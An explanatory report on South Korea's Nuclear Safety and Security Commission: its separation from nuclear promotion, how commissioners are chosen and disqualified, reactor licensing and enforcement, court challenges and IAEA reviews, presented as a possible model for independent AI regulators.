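# South Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission as a model for independent AI regulators

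## Why South Korea separated nuclear regulation from promotion

The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC) is South Korea's nuclear regulator. Nobody may build or run a reactor without its permit, and it inspects each plant from construction to dismantling. It also oversees the physical protection of nuclear material and the country's non-proliferation duties. The commission opened on 26 October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Before that, the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology was responsible for nuclear safety, but it also ran the state's nuclear research and drew up plans to expand the use of nuclear energy.

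The commission is small. Most of the engineering knowledge is at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), which dates from 1990 and carries out the technical reviews and inspections that the commission relies on. At the end of 2021 the commission had 164 full-time staff and KINS had 616, according to a 2022 commission brochure. Both deal mostly with Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned operator of the country's nuclear power plants, which had 23 reactors in early 2013.

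This history has become relevant to AI, especially in South Korea. The Ministry of Science and ICT, a successor to the old science ministry, now both promotes and regulates AI.

Promotion covers whatever a government does to expand a technology or its industry, such as funding research or helping firms export. A ministry with that job benefits from speed, while a safety regulator often has to cause delay. If one minister oversees both, the safety staff depend for their budgets and careers on someone for whom each refusal is politically damaging. Suh Kune-yull, a nuclear engineer at Seoul National University, told The Korea Herald in February 2013 that such a minister would try both to speed up development for quicker returns and to slow it down for closer inspection. He called the conflict of interest "inevitable". The usual remedy is to give the two jobs to different bodies, neither of which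 answers to the other.

### The international rule

South Korea joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1996. Article 8 of the treaty, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), obliges each country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any other body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The article doesn't specify how organisationally separate the people performing these functions must be, so a government could argue that two bureaus in one ministry are enough.

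The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set stricter requirements in its 2010 safety standard, GSR Part 1. Governments must make the regulator "effectively independent" in its safety decisions and functionally separate from anyone whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. They must not give the regulator any duty that might conflict with its safety work. The standard accepts that no regulator is entirely separate from the rest of government, but it requires freedom from undue pressure, including pressure from other departments and from "changing political circumstances".

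### The system before 2011

安 (An), in *韓国における原子力規制組織の再編過程*, a Japanese-language study of the Korean reorganisations, traces part of the separation to the country's first nuclear power plant, Kori-1, which started up in 1978. The science ministry of the day had handled both the development and the regulation of nuclear energy since 1967. Responsibility for power generation went to the commerce ministry, which already worked closely with the electricity company that built and ran the plant, while the science ministry kept research and safety.

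By 2011 the Ministry of Knowledge Economy ran the power programme, so KHNP applied for permits to the science ministry, which had no part in producing electricity. The science ministry held the legal authority, KINS did most of the scientific and technical work, and an advisory committee gave a second opinion on important matters. The committee was not much of an outside check, since by An's account the science minister chaired it. Yong Ho Ryu of KINS even wrote in the slides *Nuclear Regulatory Organization Changes in Korea* (2012) that there was "no dispute" over the regulation of power plants, because separate ministries handled promotion and regulation.

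Critics objected to the science ministry's responsibilities beyond regulation. The Atomic Energy Act put the ministry in charge of licensing and inspection, but also of a five-yearly plan to promote nuclear energy. The ministry therefore had a general interest in the success of the technology it regulated at power plants. It also regulated research reactors, and came close to inspecting itself there, because one of them was at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, which was affiliated with the ministry.

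An writes that the IAEA and some Korean academics had complained since the mid-1990s that nuclear regulation was not separate from promotion, but few people outside the field took notice. South Korea had had no major nuclear accident, and the ministry did not want to give up its regulatory role.

The fullest outside assessment of the old system came right at its end, in July 2011, when sixteen senior experts from other countries spent twelve days in South Korea. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Republic of Korea* (2011) reports that the team found no evidence that the ministry's double role had "in any way diluted" the national focus on safety, but that a law putting a single ministry in charge of both promotion and safety control did "not conform" with GSR Part 1. The team reached the second finding even though the ministry had given the two jobs to separate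 bureaus that February.

The formal case against the old system therefore rested on its structure, and nobody had shown that the structure had caused harm. The team's failure to find harm deserves only moderate weight, because it reviewed the whole regulatory system in under two weeks and relied partly on a self-assessment by the ministry and KINS.

### Three bills, an accident and a law

Reform was on the table well before Fukushima. Between July 2009 and March 2010 members of the National Assembly introduced three bills on nuclear regulation, and in August 2009 the government formally asked the IAEA for the review that took place two years later. Ryu describes the bills as sharing one goal, a standalone independent regulator. An's comparison of the texts gives a messier picture:

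| Sponsor | Proposed commission | Who would license reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chung Doo-un (ruling party) | Independent, with its own secretariat | The commission |
| Kim Choon-jin (main opposition) | Deliberative body only | Science minister |
| Kwon Young-ghil (smaller left-wing party) | Independent, with its own secretariat | Science minister |

On this reading, only Chung's bill would have moved a regulator's central power out of the ministry. Kim's would have separated regulation from promotion the opposite way, by leaving licensing with the science minister and moving nuclear research to the Ministry of Knowledge Economy. All three bills would have put the commission under the Prime Minister. An suggests this may have been because their sponsors expected the science ministry to resist anything stronger. The bills sat in committee, and An doubts that the sponsors seriously expected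 them to pass. An also interprets the ministry's new safety bureau of February 2011 as an attempt to make a separate regulator look unnecessary.

Support for nuclear power fell from 42% before the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011 to 16.9% after it, and opposition rose from 19.2% to 59.3%, according to polling by the Korea Energy Economics Institute. The ruling party did badly in by-elections on 27 April, with parliamentary and presidential elections due the following year. President Lee Myung-bak, otherwise a keen supporter of the nuclear industry, ordered the cabinet to set up a standalone regulator, and the science ministry stopped resisting the change.

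It then went further than the bills had. On 16 June the head of the ministry's nuclear safety bureau asked the parliamentary committee to strengthen the new commission's independence. The official explained that the IAEA team was due in July and that a good report would help South Korea sell reactors abroad. The country had won its first reactor export, to the United Arab Emirates, in 2009. The next day an opposition member told the committee that nobody objected to placing the commission directly under the President. One reason for making the regulator so independent was therefore to help the industry export reactors. This doesn't make the independence less real, but it suggests that support for it could weaken if it began to reduce the industry's sales.

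The National Assembly passed the law on 29 June 2011 by 189 votes to none, with two abstentions. It split the Atomic Energy Act into a safety act and a promotion act. The science ministry kept nuclear policy and research, and the commission took over safety regulation and control of KINS. The commission's chair had the rank of a minister and reported to the President.

The Fukushima accident sped up the reform and gave the new commission a higher rank. The idea of a separate regulator, the draft laws and the foreign review all predated the accident. Without it, it seems the reformers could have hoped for at most a commission under the Prime Minister, perhaps without the power to license reactors, and they might well have got nothing.

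Much of the staff work continued as before. KINS kept its duties, and its president became the commission's first vice-chair. Three months after the launch, Ryu listed "emotional separation" from promotion among the remaining challenges and mentioned concerns about a "culture of complicity" in the nuclear community. Legislation can quickly move engineers to a new employer, but it does much less to change their ties to the people they studied with or expect to work for next.

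### The 2013 dispute

The separation had lasted about fifteen months when an incoming government tried to undo it. Park Geun-hye, from the same party as Lee, won the presidential election in December 2012. In January 2013, her transition committee proposed putting the commission inside a large new ministry for science and communications, the successor to the ministry that had lost responsibility for nuclear regulation in 2011. The chair would drop from minister to vice-minister, and according to An, the commission would become an advisory body again.

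Park's aides gave two reasons, which The Korea Times' *Belittling nuclear safety* (2013) called "equally egregious". One was that the commission was so isolated from other agencies that few officials would work there. This problem was real, and a year earlier Ryu had predicted that a small, separate agency would struggle to recruit and had proposed incentives to attract competent staff. The editorial replied that nobody would think of swapping officials between the state audit board and an industry ministry just to give them more varied careers.

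The aides also said that the commission had done a poor job of monitoring and enforcement. The newspaper agreed, but blamed Lee for appointing an unsuitable chair. Two disclosures in 2012 supported the criticism. The head of Kori-1 had tried to conceal a loss of power at the reactor, and KHNP had unknowingly installed 7,682 substandard parts from fraudulent suppliers. But KHNP had been buying such parts since 2003, and for most of that time the science ministry was the regulator that failed to notice. The purchases were therefore a weak reason to return regulation to that ministry.

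Scientists were among the loudest opponents. The Korean Federation of Science and Technology Societies surveyed 2,005 of them between 30 January and 3 February 2013, and 72.3% said that the commission should remain an independent body. In the same survey, 76% wanted the new science ministry to oversee nuclear research, The Korea Herald reported. They wanted the ministry to promote nuclear energy and a separate body to regulate it. The survey is weak evidence of what the wider public thought, but the scientists' support for an independent regulator is telling because many of them stood to gain from a powerful science ministry.

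Most of the speakers at a parliamentary hearing on 5 February also opposed the plan, and members of the ruling party came to share the objection. Negotiators from the two main parties considered placing the commission under the Prime Minister's Office, the environment ministry or the ministry of public administration instead, though the opposition preferred to leave it where it was. The parties settled on the Prime Minister's Office, and the National Assembly passed the change on 22 March 2013. In a newspaper's late-February tally of six disputed items, which An reproduces, the commission was the only one on which the two sides had compromised. The transition committee had got its way on four others, and one was still open.

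An explains both reorganisations by the interests of politicians. In this account, supporting an independent regulator wins votes when an election is near and the public is alarmed, as in 2011. Early in a new president's term, with no national election near, politicians prefer a regulator they can control. The theory fits, but it rests on two cases in which the electoral calendar and the level of public alarm changed together, so it is hard to tell which factor mattered. It also explains the transition committee's plan better than the plan's defeat, which happened just when, according to the theory, a new president should be strongest.

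The commission lost rank when its chair became a vice-minister and no longer reported to the President. An considers this a serious blow because full ministers make the final decisions on promoting nuclear power, and a vice-minister has to stand up to them. In 2011, the IAEA's reviewers had listed direct access to the President among the new law's advantages.

The commission kept its legal powers when it was moved under the Prime Minister. It remained a central administrative agency that makes its own decisions, and the Prime Minister, who can generally suspend or cancel the acts of government agencies, still could not do so with its decisions on safety. That exemption had been in the law from the start, but it mattered more once the Prime Minister was the commission's immediate superior. When the reviewers returned in December 2014, they learned that the move had "no effect" on the commission's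 responsibilities or functions. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Extended Follow-up Mission* confirmed the commission's independence and did not mention its lost access to the President.

An and the IAEA disagree less than it seems. The IAEA reviewers were checking what the law allowed the commission to do, while An was asking how much influence its chair would have in an argument with a minister. South Korea still met the legal test for separation, since the commission did not answer to any ministry that promotes nuclear energy. But the commission now answered to the Prime Minister, as did the government's commission for nuclear promotion.

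## How commissioners are chosen, protected and disqualified

Because the same Prime Minister oversees both nuclear regulation and nuclear promotion, the regulator's independence depends a good deal on who its commissioners are and how hard they are to remove. The rules are in its founding law, the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission* (2011).

### Nine seats

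The Act, as amended to December 2015, provides for nine commissioners. The chair and the secretary-general, who also heads the staff, work full-time, and the other seven work part-time. Asia Economy described the same arrangement in November 2024. Commissioners must know nuclear safety well, but the Act also calls for a mix of fields that includes medicine, law and the social sciences.

The President formally appoints all nine commissioners. The Prime Minister proposes the chair, the chair proposes four more members (including the secretary-general), and the National Assembly recommends the last four. The original 2011 text, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), gave the Assembly no seats. The amendment that moved the commission under the Prime Minister also added the first members from outside the executive.

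When all nine seats are filled, the five members who come through the executive can approve a decision without those four, because a decision needs yes votes from more than half of the sitting members.

| Seats filled | Votes needed | Executive members | Assembly members | Who can carry a vote alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Executive members, if all agree |
| 8 (one executive seat empty) | 5 | 4 | 4 | Neither group |
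| 7 (two Assembly seats empty) | 4 | 5 | 2 | Executive members, with one to spare |
| 7 (two executive seats empty) | 4 | 3 | 4 | Assembly members, if all agree |

When the commission is full and one of the executive's five members dissents, the other four need an Assembly member's vote to pass a decision. If two Assembly seats are empty, the four can win on their own, even if both remaining Assembly members side with the dissenter. An empty seat can lower the number of votes needed because the majority is calculated from sitting members. An absent member still counts as a sitting member, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

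Vacancies are common. According to the minutes of its 200th meeting, *제200회 원자력안전위원회 회의록* (2024), the commission had eight sitting members on 12 September 2024, and seven attended. Passing anything required five votes. The minutes of the 224th meeting, *제224회 원자력안전위원회 의사록* (2025), list only six sitting members on 13 November 2025, when the commission extended the life of the Kori-2 reactor, so four votes would have been enough. The extension passed five to one, according to *South Korea extends Kori 2 operation* in Nuclear Engineering International. The Act sets no deadline for filling a seat, so the Assembly or the President can leave one empty by doing nothing.

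The table shows how members got their seats, which is only a rough guide to how they will vote. The Act doesn't specify how the parties should share the Assembly's four seats. If the governing party fills two of them, seven of the nine commissioners come from the President's side. But a new president inherits commissioners the last one chose, and may have to wait years for a majority.

### Protection in office

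Commissioners serve three years and can serve a second term, which gives them some reason to please whoever would propose them again.

The government can dismiss a commissioner only for long-term incapacity, disqualification, breach of official duties or illicit gain from the commission's business. Disagreeing with the government is not a ground for dismissal. Breach of duty is the vaguest ground, because the Act doesn't specify how serious the breach must be or who decides whether it happened. The Assembly can also impeach the chair for breaking the law.

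These protections seem to have held for the commission's chairs. Yoo Guk-hee became chair under President Moon Jae-in, who wanted to phase out nuclear power. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, won office in 2022 promising to reverse the phase-out, and *Internal Criticism within Wonanwi over 'Independence Controversy'*, by the reporter Lee Jun-hyung, called Yoo "inevitably a burden" for Yoon. Yet Yoo was still chair in September 2024. The commission's press releases (2026) show that Yoon's own choice, Choi Won-ho, was also still chair in November 2026, more than a year after Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, became president. A chair who keeps the job after a change of government is at least free to disagree with the new government, though this doesn't show that either chair did.

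The Act also forbids "any unjust instruction or interference" with a commissioner. This protection is limited because the word "unjust" implies that some instructions are acceptable, and because the Act sets no penalty for violating the ban. The Act's only criminal provision punishes members of the commission's advisory committees who take benefits from the industry.

The exemption from the Prime Minister's power to overrule agencies is firmer. It covers granting and revoking permits, choosing KINS's president and executives, approving executives at the institute for non-proliferation, and anything else a presidential decree adds. Fines on operators are a separate item in the commission's list of duties, and the exemption doesn't include them, so they are protected only if the decree adds them.

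The Prime Minister can't cancel a reactor's permit but can still influence the standards for future reactors. In 2013 the Assembly turned many of the detailed rules that the commission had issued under three safety laws into ordinances of the Prime Minister. To seek a new law, the chair has to recommend a bill to the Prime Minister.

### The disqualification rule

Article 10 of the Act bars members of political parties from the commission. It also bars anyone who, in the previous three years, worked for a "user of nuclear energy" or took part in a user's projects, including contract research. The article sets no minimum sum and makes no exception for minor roles. A commissioner disqualified under the article loses the seat automatically.

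The rule is meant to keep the industry from regulating itself through friendly experts, but South Korea's nuclear field is small. KHNP runs all the nuclear power plants, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute is at the centre of the research. A Korean nuclear engineer who has had no project with either for three years may well be retired or abroad. The rule is much less likely to exclude lawyers, doctors and campaigners, who rarely do contract research for a nuclear operator.

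The commission lost much of its membership in 2018 because of the rule. Five commissioners resigned over disqualification in the four months from July, according to legal researcher Hwang Chungman in *A study on the Expertise and Independence of the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission* (2019). Hwang concluded that Article 10, which was meant to make regulation effective, was preventing the commission from working normally.

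In a newspaper column that November, Min Byung-joo, a visiting professor at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology and a critic of the nuclear phase-out, listed the remaining commissioners as a lawyer, an environmental campaigner with a degree in Chinese, a professor of chemical engineering and a civil servant with a degree in social welfare. None of them was a nuclear engineer. Meanwhile, a finished reactor, Shin-Kori 4, was waiting for its operating licence, and Min estimated that the wait cost about 2 billion won a day.

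The Act requires a majority of sitting members, so three of the four commissioners would have been enough, but Min blamed the wait on a quorum of five. The commissioners may have been reluctant to license a reactor with more than half the seats empty. The commission's agenda paper, *신고리 원자력발전소 4호기 운영허가(안)* (2019), records that the licence came up for decision on 1 February 2019, under a new chair.

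### The resignation of Kang Jung-min

The best-known commissioner to lose office was the chair, Kang Jung-min. Kang had a doctorate in nuclear engineering from Tokyo and had once worked at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. From July 2015 Kang was a researcher at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, studying subjects including the risk of fires in spent-fuel pools. Moon appointed Kang to a three-year term that began in January 2018, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) (2018), a group of experts to which Kang belonged.

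That October, lawmakers confronted Kang with an allegation that the research institute had provided 6.7 million won, about $5,900, in research funds in 2015, while Kang was teaching at a university in Daejeon. Any payment from 2015 was less than three years old when Kang took office. On 12 October Kang promised to await the state audit board's findings. Later that month Kang resigned, hours before a scheduled appearance at a parliamentary audit, and the government accepted the resignation at once. Lawmakers from the ruling party and the opposition accused Kang of dodging their questions, according to the reporter Kang Ki-hun in *NSSC head resigns before audit*.

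The rule is part of the Act, although the newspaper described it as an internal regulation against receiving funds. The legal test is whether someone took part in a nuclear user's project. A research payment suggests that Kang did, but it does not prove a violation. Because Kang resigned, nobody had to decide whether Article 10 had already ended the appointment.

Even so, the case is a useful test of the rule. It applied to a president's own choice, over a small sum, and members of the president's party joined in the criticism. A vaguer rule against "conflicts of interest" would have been easier to argue away. But the rule did little here to serve its original purpose. During a public consultation in 2017, Kang had spoken against finishing two new reactors, and $5,900 is unlikely to have made Kang favor the industry. The problem also came to light ten months too late. A check before the appointment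 could have prevented the commission from losing its chair.

Hwang proposed narrowing the grounds for disqualification and strengthening the duty to avoid conflicts of interest. The Act already requires commissioners to recuse themselves from some cases, for example those involving them or a relative. Relying more on recusal would allow engineers with an old, minor contract to serve. But it would work badly for anyone with closer ties to KHNP, because they would have to sit out every matter involving the company and would miss most of the commission's important business.

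### The fight over appointments

Pro-nuclear critics say Moon used appointments to turn the commission against nuclear power. Min wrote that choosing Kang, an opponent of new reactors, abandoned the commission's independence and expertise. On taking office, Kang had promised never to call a safe thing unsafe or use excessive regulation to hurt people in the industry. Jeong Dong-wook, president of the Korean Nuclear Society, made a broader complaint in *Securing the Independence of the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission* (March 2022), comparing such an appointment to putting someone who wants to abolish cars in charge of vehicle inspections.

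Both argued that the law should bar anti-nuclear activists as well as people with ties to the industry. The Act does treat the two groups differently. Kim Ho-cheol, one of the commissioners remaining in 2018, had represented opponents of the Wolsong-1 reactor in court and gave up the case on joining the commission. The Act would exclude Kim only from that case, while an engineer with a small KHNP contract loses the seat altogether. Jeong also cited the IAEA, whose rule against undue influence isn't limited to influence from the industry.

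However, a ban on activists would be hard to write fairly. Nearly every qualified person has an opinion about nuclear power, and opinions are harder to document than contracts. Barring opponents while admitting enthusiasts would bias the commission in favor of nuclear power.

The most telling criticism came from a commissioner, Lee Byung-ryeong, who had led the development of South Korea's own reactor design and joined the commission in 2019 on the recommendation of the main opposition party. In April 2022 Lee told Asia Economy that the commission was biased and treated the views of nuclear experts as minority opinions. Lee was reportedly the only nuclear expert on it, had tried to resign the year before, and wanted experts in six of the nine seats. Lee knew the commission from the inside, but had also spent a career building the technology it regulated. These critics said much more about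 who sat on the commission than about decisions it had got wrong. The licence for Shin-Kori 4 came up for decision while Moon was still president, which fits poorly with the idea that the commission was simply an instrument of the phase-out.

Under Yoon, the concern was instead about ties to the promotion of nuclear technology. Choi, whom Yoon appointed in November 2024, had worked at the science ministry and then as the President's secretary for research and development, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Appoints Choi Won-ho, Former Secretary for Research and Development Innovation*. Article 10 does not disqualify people who come from a ministry that promotes nuclear technology, because it covers people from nuclear users and their associations, not from ministries.

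Anti-nuclear groups have mainly protested the commission's haste and the political pressure on it. Civic groups called the Kori-2 approval a "hasty review" (Bizhankook, *Civil Society Denounces Extension of Kori Unit 2 until 2033*). After the commission extended the operating lives of Kori-3 and Kori-4 in October 2026, with five votes in favour (김, 2026, *원안위, 고리 원전 3·4호기 계속운전 허가*), a Busan coalition demanded that the commission be dissolved. The coalition said that politicians had pressed for a quick review and that the commissioners had met only twice to consider it (옥, 2026, *부산 탈핵단체, 고리 3·4호기 수명연장 승인 규탄*). The commissioners did meet only twice, but KINS had already spent four years on the technical review.

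Both approvals came while Lee Jae-myung, whose government opposed building new reactors, was president and Yoon's appointee chaired the commission. If politics does influence the commission, the president who appointed its members may have more influence than the one in office.

### The admission of 2022

The commission conceded part of the criticism on 24 March 2022, two weeks after Yoon's election. Cho Jeong-ah, the head of its safety policy bureau, told a seminar at the National Assembly that the commission was receiving "disappointing evaluations in terms of independence and expertise". Cho said that its position under the Prime Minister raised concerns about its independence, and called for discussions about moving it under the President. The commission also wanted full-time commissioners, because part-timers could not give matters continuous, professional attention. Lee Jun-hyung, in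 *NSSC Acknowledges 'Independence Controversy'*, called this the first time the commission had officially accepted such criticism.

Cho spoke at a seminar on how to promote nuclear power under the new government, hosted by a lawmaker from Yoon's party. Lee Jun-hyung interpreted the remarks as aimed at that government. Cho was also reporting other people's low opinion of the commission, which falls short of admitting bias. Remarks about the commission's lack of independence, made just as a critical president-elect was preparing to take office, are weak evidence about its past decisions and better evidence of how closely it watches the presidency.

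The proposed move would have raised the commission's standing relative to the ministries, which is why Hwang had recommended it in 2019. But it also would not have addressed the critics' main complaint, which was about a president's appointments, because the President would still have made them.

Yoon had promised to secure the commission's independence, and his nominee for Prime Minister, Han Duck-soo, spoke of creating a more independent commission if the existing one could not do its job. But the commission stayed under the Prime Minister throughout Yoon's presidency. In November 2024 it still had only two full-time members.

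## How the commission licenses and polices reactors

Much of the commission's heaviest work is now deciding whether old reactors may keep running, because the operating licences of ten South Korean reactors expire by 2030. In October 2026 it approved ten more years of operation for Kori-3 and Kori-4, two 1,025-megawatt reactors near Busan.

### One decision from start to finish

An operator that wants continued operation makes two filings. It submits a periodic safety review, which covers the state of the reactor and how its parts will age over the extra years. It also applies to change its operating licence and attaches a study of the radiation that people nearby could receive, after collecting residents' opinions. KINS reviews all of this, an advisory committee of up to 15 experts checks KINS's work, and then the commissioners decide. NSSC press releases give the dates for Kori-3 and Kori-4:

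| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 26 September 2022 | KHNP submits the safety review and KINS starts work |
| 16 November 2023 | KHNP applies to change the licences |
| 28 September 2024 | Kori-3's 40-year design life ends |
| 6 August 2025 | Kori-4's design life ends |
| March to September 2026 | The advisory committee checks KINS's results |
| September 2026 | KINS finishes, after about four years |
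| 15 October 2026 | Commissioners discuss the application for the first time |
| 27 October 2026 | Commissioners approve it |

The two reactors share a design, but KINS assessed them separately because they have different operating and maintenance histories.

The highest calculated radiation doses were about 40% of the limits. For normal operation the dose was 0.096 millisieverts, against a limit of 0.25, and for accidents it was 103.3, against a limit of 250. (Most people receive a few millisieverts a year from natural sources.) The accident figure is only as reliable as the list of accidents it is based on, though, and that list has caused the commission trouble more than once.

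At the October 15 meeting, the commissioners asked for more material on the public hearing and on the remaining life of major equipment. Approval required four votes, and twelve days later all seven sitting members voted, five in favour and two against (이, 2026, *고리 3·4호기 수명연장…AI시대 '2.05GW 무탄소 전력' 돌아온다*).

Even with the approval, KHNP cannot restart the reactors until it has replaced and improved equipment and the commission has confirmed the work on site. KHNP plans to restart both in the first half of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027* (2026).

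The ten-year extension runs from the end of the design life, not from the approval. Kori-3 must stop in September 2034, so it will operate for less than eight of those ten years. Financial News' *Only 1 of 10 aging nuclear reactors approved for life extension* (2026) attributes the lost time to a system in which a review takes three to four years. But KHNP filed for Kori-3 only two years before the design life ended, so a review of that length was bound to leave the reactor idle. Whoever is at fault, the commissioners are under pressure because they receive the file when the reactor is already idle and losing money.

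### How far the commissioners depend on KINS

Each stage of the procedure is mostly a check of the paperwork from the stage before. KHNP analyses its own reactor, KINS reviews the analysis, the committee reviews KINS's findings, and the commissioners, most of them part-time, hear the result. For Kori-2, Kori-3 and Kori-4, the committee concluded that KINS's results were appropriate. That could mean KINS does good work, or that fifteen outside experts can't do much more in six months than look for obvious mistakes in a four-year study.

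The commissioners can question KINS and ask for more material. But a commissioner who doubts an answer has no engineers other than those at KINS to redo the calculation, so the realistic choices are to vote no or ask for a delay.

Delaying a decision does have some effect. The commission considered Kori-2 in September and October 2025 but approved it only at a third meeting in November. Asia Business Daily's *While U.S. and Europe Run for 56 Years* described the October postponement as effectively the work of one opponent, and put the cost of the idle reactor at about 1 billion won a day. The objections didn't change the outcome, but in December the commission told the President that it would clarify which accidents a radiation study must cover, because the Kori-2 case had raised complaints that the rules were ambiguous, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Commission to Establish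 Dedicated SMR Safety Standards* (2025).

Outsiders can follow much of this because the commission generally meets in the open and publishes agenda papers and minutes. The verbatim minutes are more useful than the summaries. NSSC's *제208회 원자력안전위원회 회의록* (2025) records who said what, and its discussion of two agenda items fills about seventy pages. The summary minutes for the Kori-2 decision take three pages to cover a meeting that ended seven hours after it began. They record that the commissioners approved the extension by a vote, but not how many voted against.

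KHNP's application for Kori-3 and Kori-4 was online before the vote, but the commission had not yet published the results of the KINS and committee reviews, though it planned to. Outside experts could therefore check the operator's case before the decision, but not the full reasoning of the regulator's experts.

### What the commission caught and what others reported

The commission faced its first serious test of enforcement less than four months after it was set up. On 9 February 2012, with Kori-1 shut down for refuelling, workers testing a protective relay cut off the plant's outside power by mistake. One emergency diesel generator was out for maintenance and the other failed to start, so the plant had no mains or emergency power for 12 minutes. Because fuel gives off heat even after a reactor is shut down, the cooling water warmed from about 37°C to 58°C. Nobody was hurt, but the plant's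 managers agreed to hide what had happened.

A member of Busan's city council uncovered the blackout after hearing talk that began in a restaurant, and asked the plant about it. KHNP then reported the blackout to the commission on 12 March, 32 days late. By then Kori-1 was running again. Reactors need a regular inspection before they restart, so inspectors had dealt with the plant after the blackout without learning of it. The commission ordered the reactor to stop, investigated, and allowed a restart in July. Prosecutors charged the plant's former head and other managers.

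The case of the forged certificates was similar. In November 2012 the Ministry of Knowledge Economy and KHNP disclosed that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates, which covered the 7,682 substandard parts. KHNP had begun investigating after a tip from an outsider. It shut down two reactors at Yonggwang, where most of the parts had gone. The commission set up a joint investigation with outside experts, which found more forgeries.

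In the spring of 2013 an informant wrote to the commission's hotline about control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. The commission investigated and found that a testing company had falsified the results of tests of whether the cables would survive an accident. On 28 May it ordered two reactors, Shin-Kori 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1, shut down and kept a third, Shin-Kori 1, from restarting. All three stayed shut until January 2014 while KHNP replaced the cables. A wider government check, published in October 2013, found 277 forged documents among about 22,000 for the reactors in operation. By then prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former head of KHNP.

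Outsiders revealed the problem in all three cases. The commission did better once it knew. It stopped reactors just before a summer of electricity shortages, and followed the cable tip well beyond the plant the informant had named. In 2014 the National Assembly extended the commission's inspections to suppliers and raised the maximum penalty surcharge a hundredfold, to 5 billion won.

Inspectors do find problems on their own. Kim's *Nuclear Safety Commission Approves Restart of Gori Unit 3 Reactor* reports that a regular inspection of Kori-3 that began in 2019 found five places where builders had left gaps in the containment building's concrete, and six foreign objects in the steam generator tubes. KHNP had to deal with both before the restart. When Hanul-4 shut down unexpectedly in August 2026, the commission traced the shutdown to a failed switch connection and foreign material in a measuring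 instrument.

An inspector who knows where to look can find these physical defects, but a forged certificate looks like a real one, and a concealed blackout leaves little to see a month later. A regulator needs insiders who are willing to talk to uncover that kind of deception. The commission seems to have accepted this, because it now pays for information. In December 2025 the NSSC announced rewards totaling 26 million won for nine reports, including one about unreported faulty operation of circuit breakers. The rewards average less than 3 million won per report, which is not much for someone risking a career in an industry with one big employer.

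### The commission in court

Wolsong-1, a Canadian-designed reactor, reached the end of its 30-year design life in November 2012. The commission extended its operation to 2022 in the early hours of 27 February 2015, after a long meeting. Seven commissioners voted in favour and two walked out in protest before the vote. More than 2,000 citizens sued over the extension.

On 7 February 2017 the Seoul Administrative Court annulled the extension on four grounds:

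- KHNP had not submitted all the documents that the law required, including a comparison of the plant before and after the changes.
- Officials had approved some of the changes themselves, when the commissioners should have deliberated on them.
- Two of the commissioners who took part were ineligible under the disqualification rule.
- The safety review had not applied the latest technical standards, although the commission had used some of them for the newer reactors next door.

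Only the last ground is directly about safety, and the court did not find that Wolsong-1 was dangerous. The other grounds are about procedure, but they matter because the commission's claim to independence rests on commissioners, rather than officials, making the decisions.

The ruling had limited effect. The commission appealed, and the reactor could keep operating in the meantime. In June 2018 KHNP decided to close it early, saying it was uneconomic, and the commission approved the permanent shutdown in December 2019. An appeal court then dismissed the lawsuit in 2020 because there was no longer an extension to argue about. No higher court decided whether the four grounds were right.

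The case of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 ended differently. KHNP applied to build these two reactors in September 2012, and the commission granted the permit in June 2016. Greenpeace and several hundred citizens challenged it. On 14 February 2019 the same court found the permit unlawful because two ineligible commissioners had again taken part and because KHNP's radiation study had left out the effects of severe accidents, which badly damage the reactor core.

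But the court let the permit stand. South Korean law allows a judge to leave an unlawful decision in force if cancelling it would seriously harm the public interest. Construction was well advanced, and the court expected cancellation to stop work for about four years and cost more than 1 trillion won. The plaintiffs appealed and lost.

This result is uncomfortable because a project costs more to cancel the further it has got, so an operator that builds quickly is partly protected against the regulator's mistakes. The plaintiffs had sued within months of the permit, but the court took more than two years to rule. If the judge had suspended construction at the start, the balance could have been quite different.

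The project went ahead, with the reactors renamed Saeul 3 and 4. NSSC's *새울 원자력발전소 3호기 운영허가(안)* (2025) proposed an operating licence for Saeul 3, which the commissioners approved on 30 December 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it was the first operating permit for a new reactor under President Lee Jae-myung.

The severe-accident ruling seems to have had some influence, even though the plaintiffs lost. When the commission approved Kori-3 and Kori-4, it said the accident doses it had checked included those from severe accidents. But almost seven years after the judgment, it was still promising to clarify which accidents a study has to cover.

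### Foreign reviewers and the missing comparison

The IAEA sent a team to review the system in 2024, as it had in 2011 and 2014. The team, made up of four IAEA staff and 17 regulators from 14 countries, spent 12 days in South Korea and watched inspections at sites including a working power plant, a plant under construction and a research reactor. Its leader, Laura Dudes of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the country had made "significant strides in establishing an independent regulatory body", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

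The team's recommendations were mostly about documents. It asked the government to complete its national safety policy and the commission to add to its management procedures. It also wanted the law to state clearly that the operator of a nuclear facility is primarily responsible for its safety. This principle is among the most basic in nuclear regulation, and it is surprising that the statutes were still unclear on it 13 years after the reform.

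The IAEA reviewers praised the close relationship between the commission and KINS, particularly at the regional offices. That closeness probably helps day-to-day inspection, but it also makes commissioners less likely to challenge KINS on important decisions. IAEA teams come at the government's invitation and mainly compare laws and procedures with the agency's standards. They don't redo a reactor's safety analysis, so a good report from them is weak evidence that the commission's decisions are sound.

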